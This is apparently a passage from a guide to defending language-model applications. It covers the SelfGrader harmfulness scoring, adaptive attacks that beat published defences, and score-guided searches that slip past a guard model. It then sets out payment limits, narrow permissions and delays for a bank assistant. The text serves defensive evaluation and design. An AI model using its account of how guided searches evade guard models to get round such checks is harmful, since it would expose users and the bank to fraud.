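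Another approach is to ask about harmlessness directly. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model twice to grade a request from 0 to 9, once for maliciousness and once for benignness. The program subtracts the benignness grade from 9 and averages the result with the maliciousness grade. A question about how burglars choose houses might get 6 for maliciousness and 7 for benignness, which gives (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. With a threshold of 5, the request passes, although the maliciousness grade alone would have blocked it. Zhang and colleagues report low false alarm rates, but the same model gives both grades, so if it misinterprets a request, both may be wrong.

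### Testing with an attacker who adapts

Developers usually test a defence on attacks that existed before it, and these can fail for reasons an attacker could easily correct. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

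The number of attempts alone doesn't explain such a difference. Kanwat's fixed attacks got past the retrained model at most 2% of the time. One of Kanwat's searches tried 684 variations on each of the 50 texts without using the guard model's score, and it succeeded on 4. If each attempt had even a 0.8% chance of success, independent of the others, the search would have succeeded on almost all of them. The guided search succeeded on 47 with fewer than half as many attempts. It could follow small changes in the score, and it had a wider choice of harmless text to add. Showing users only a verdict makes this kind of search harder, but not for an attacker who has downloaded the same guard model.

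A useful adaptive test needs a capable attacker, because a weak search can make any defence look good. Kanwat first ran both searches on the original guard model, and each succeeded on all 50 texts. This showed that the searches worked, so a later failure could be evidence that the defence was effective. The tester should also count how many harmful requests get through at least once, because an average over all attempts hides the few that succeed.

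Evaluators should report what the attacker could see and how many attempts the attacker had. Kanwat's attacker had the guard model's weights and scores, while the public in Anthropic's demonstration had a grader and a week. A bank would want to know how an attacker's success grows with effort, because it can limit attempts per account. An adaptive test can't prove that a stronger attacker would fail, but if a modest search succeeds, the bank knows that it can't rely on the validator alone.

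### Limiting what a missed attack can do

A builder can reduce the harm from missed attacks by restricting what the application does with text that may be unsafe. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to get the bank's assistant to send them £5,000 each time, and the validators miss 5% of them. The bank loses 50 × £5,000, or £250,000. Halving the miss rate would halve that loss. Requiring a person's approval for payments over £100 to new accounts would cut it to at most £5,000 with the original validators, as long as each attempt can make only one payment and staff reject the larger ones.

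Such a limit has to be in the payment system, where the generator can't change it. A successful attack may override an instruction in the generator's prompt not to exceed £100. The application also has to enforce the validators' verdicts, which the one in Anthropic's red-teaming programme failed to do when it kept sending tokens after an alarm.

Permissions can follow the same principle. An assistant that summarises letters doesn't need access to the payment tool. If it has to pass information to one that can make payments, the application can restrict the message to an amount, a date and an account number. A planted instruction can't fit into those fields, although a dishonest letter can still give a false amount. The bank can ask the customer to confirm the details before it pays.

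Delays help when an action is hard to reverse. Holding the first payment to a new account for a day gives the customer time to notice it and the bank time to run slower checks. Delaying every payment would irritate customers, so the bank might apply the delay only to new accounts and large sums. Nobody can take back information once a user has read it, so for answers to questions the builder can instead limit what the generator has access to, for example by giving it only the logged-in customer's records. Then, even if an attack gets past every validator, the generator has no other customer's records to reveal.
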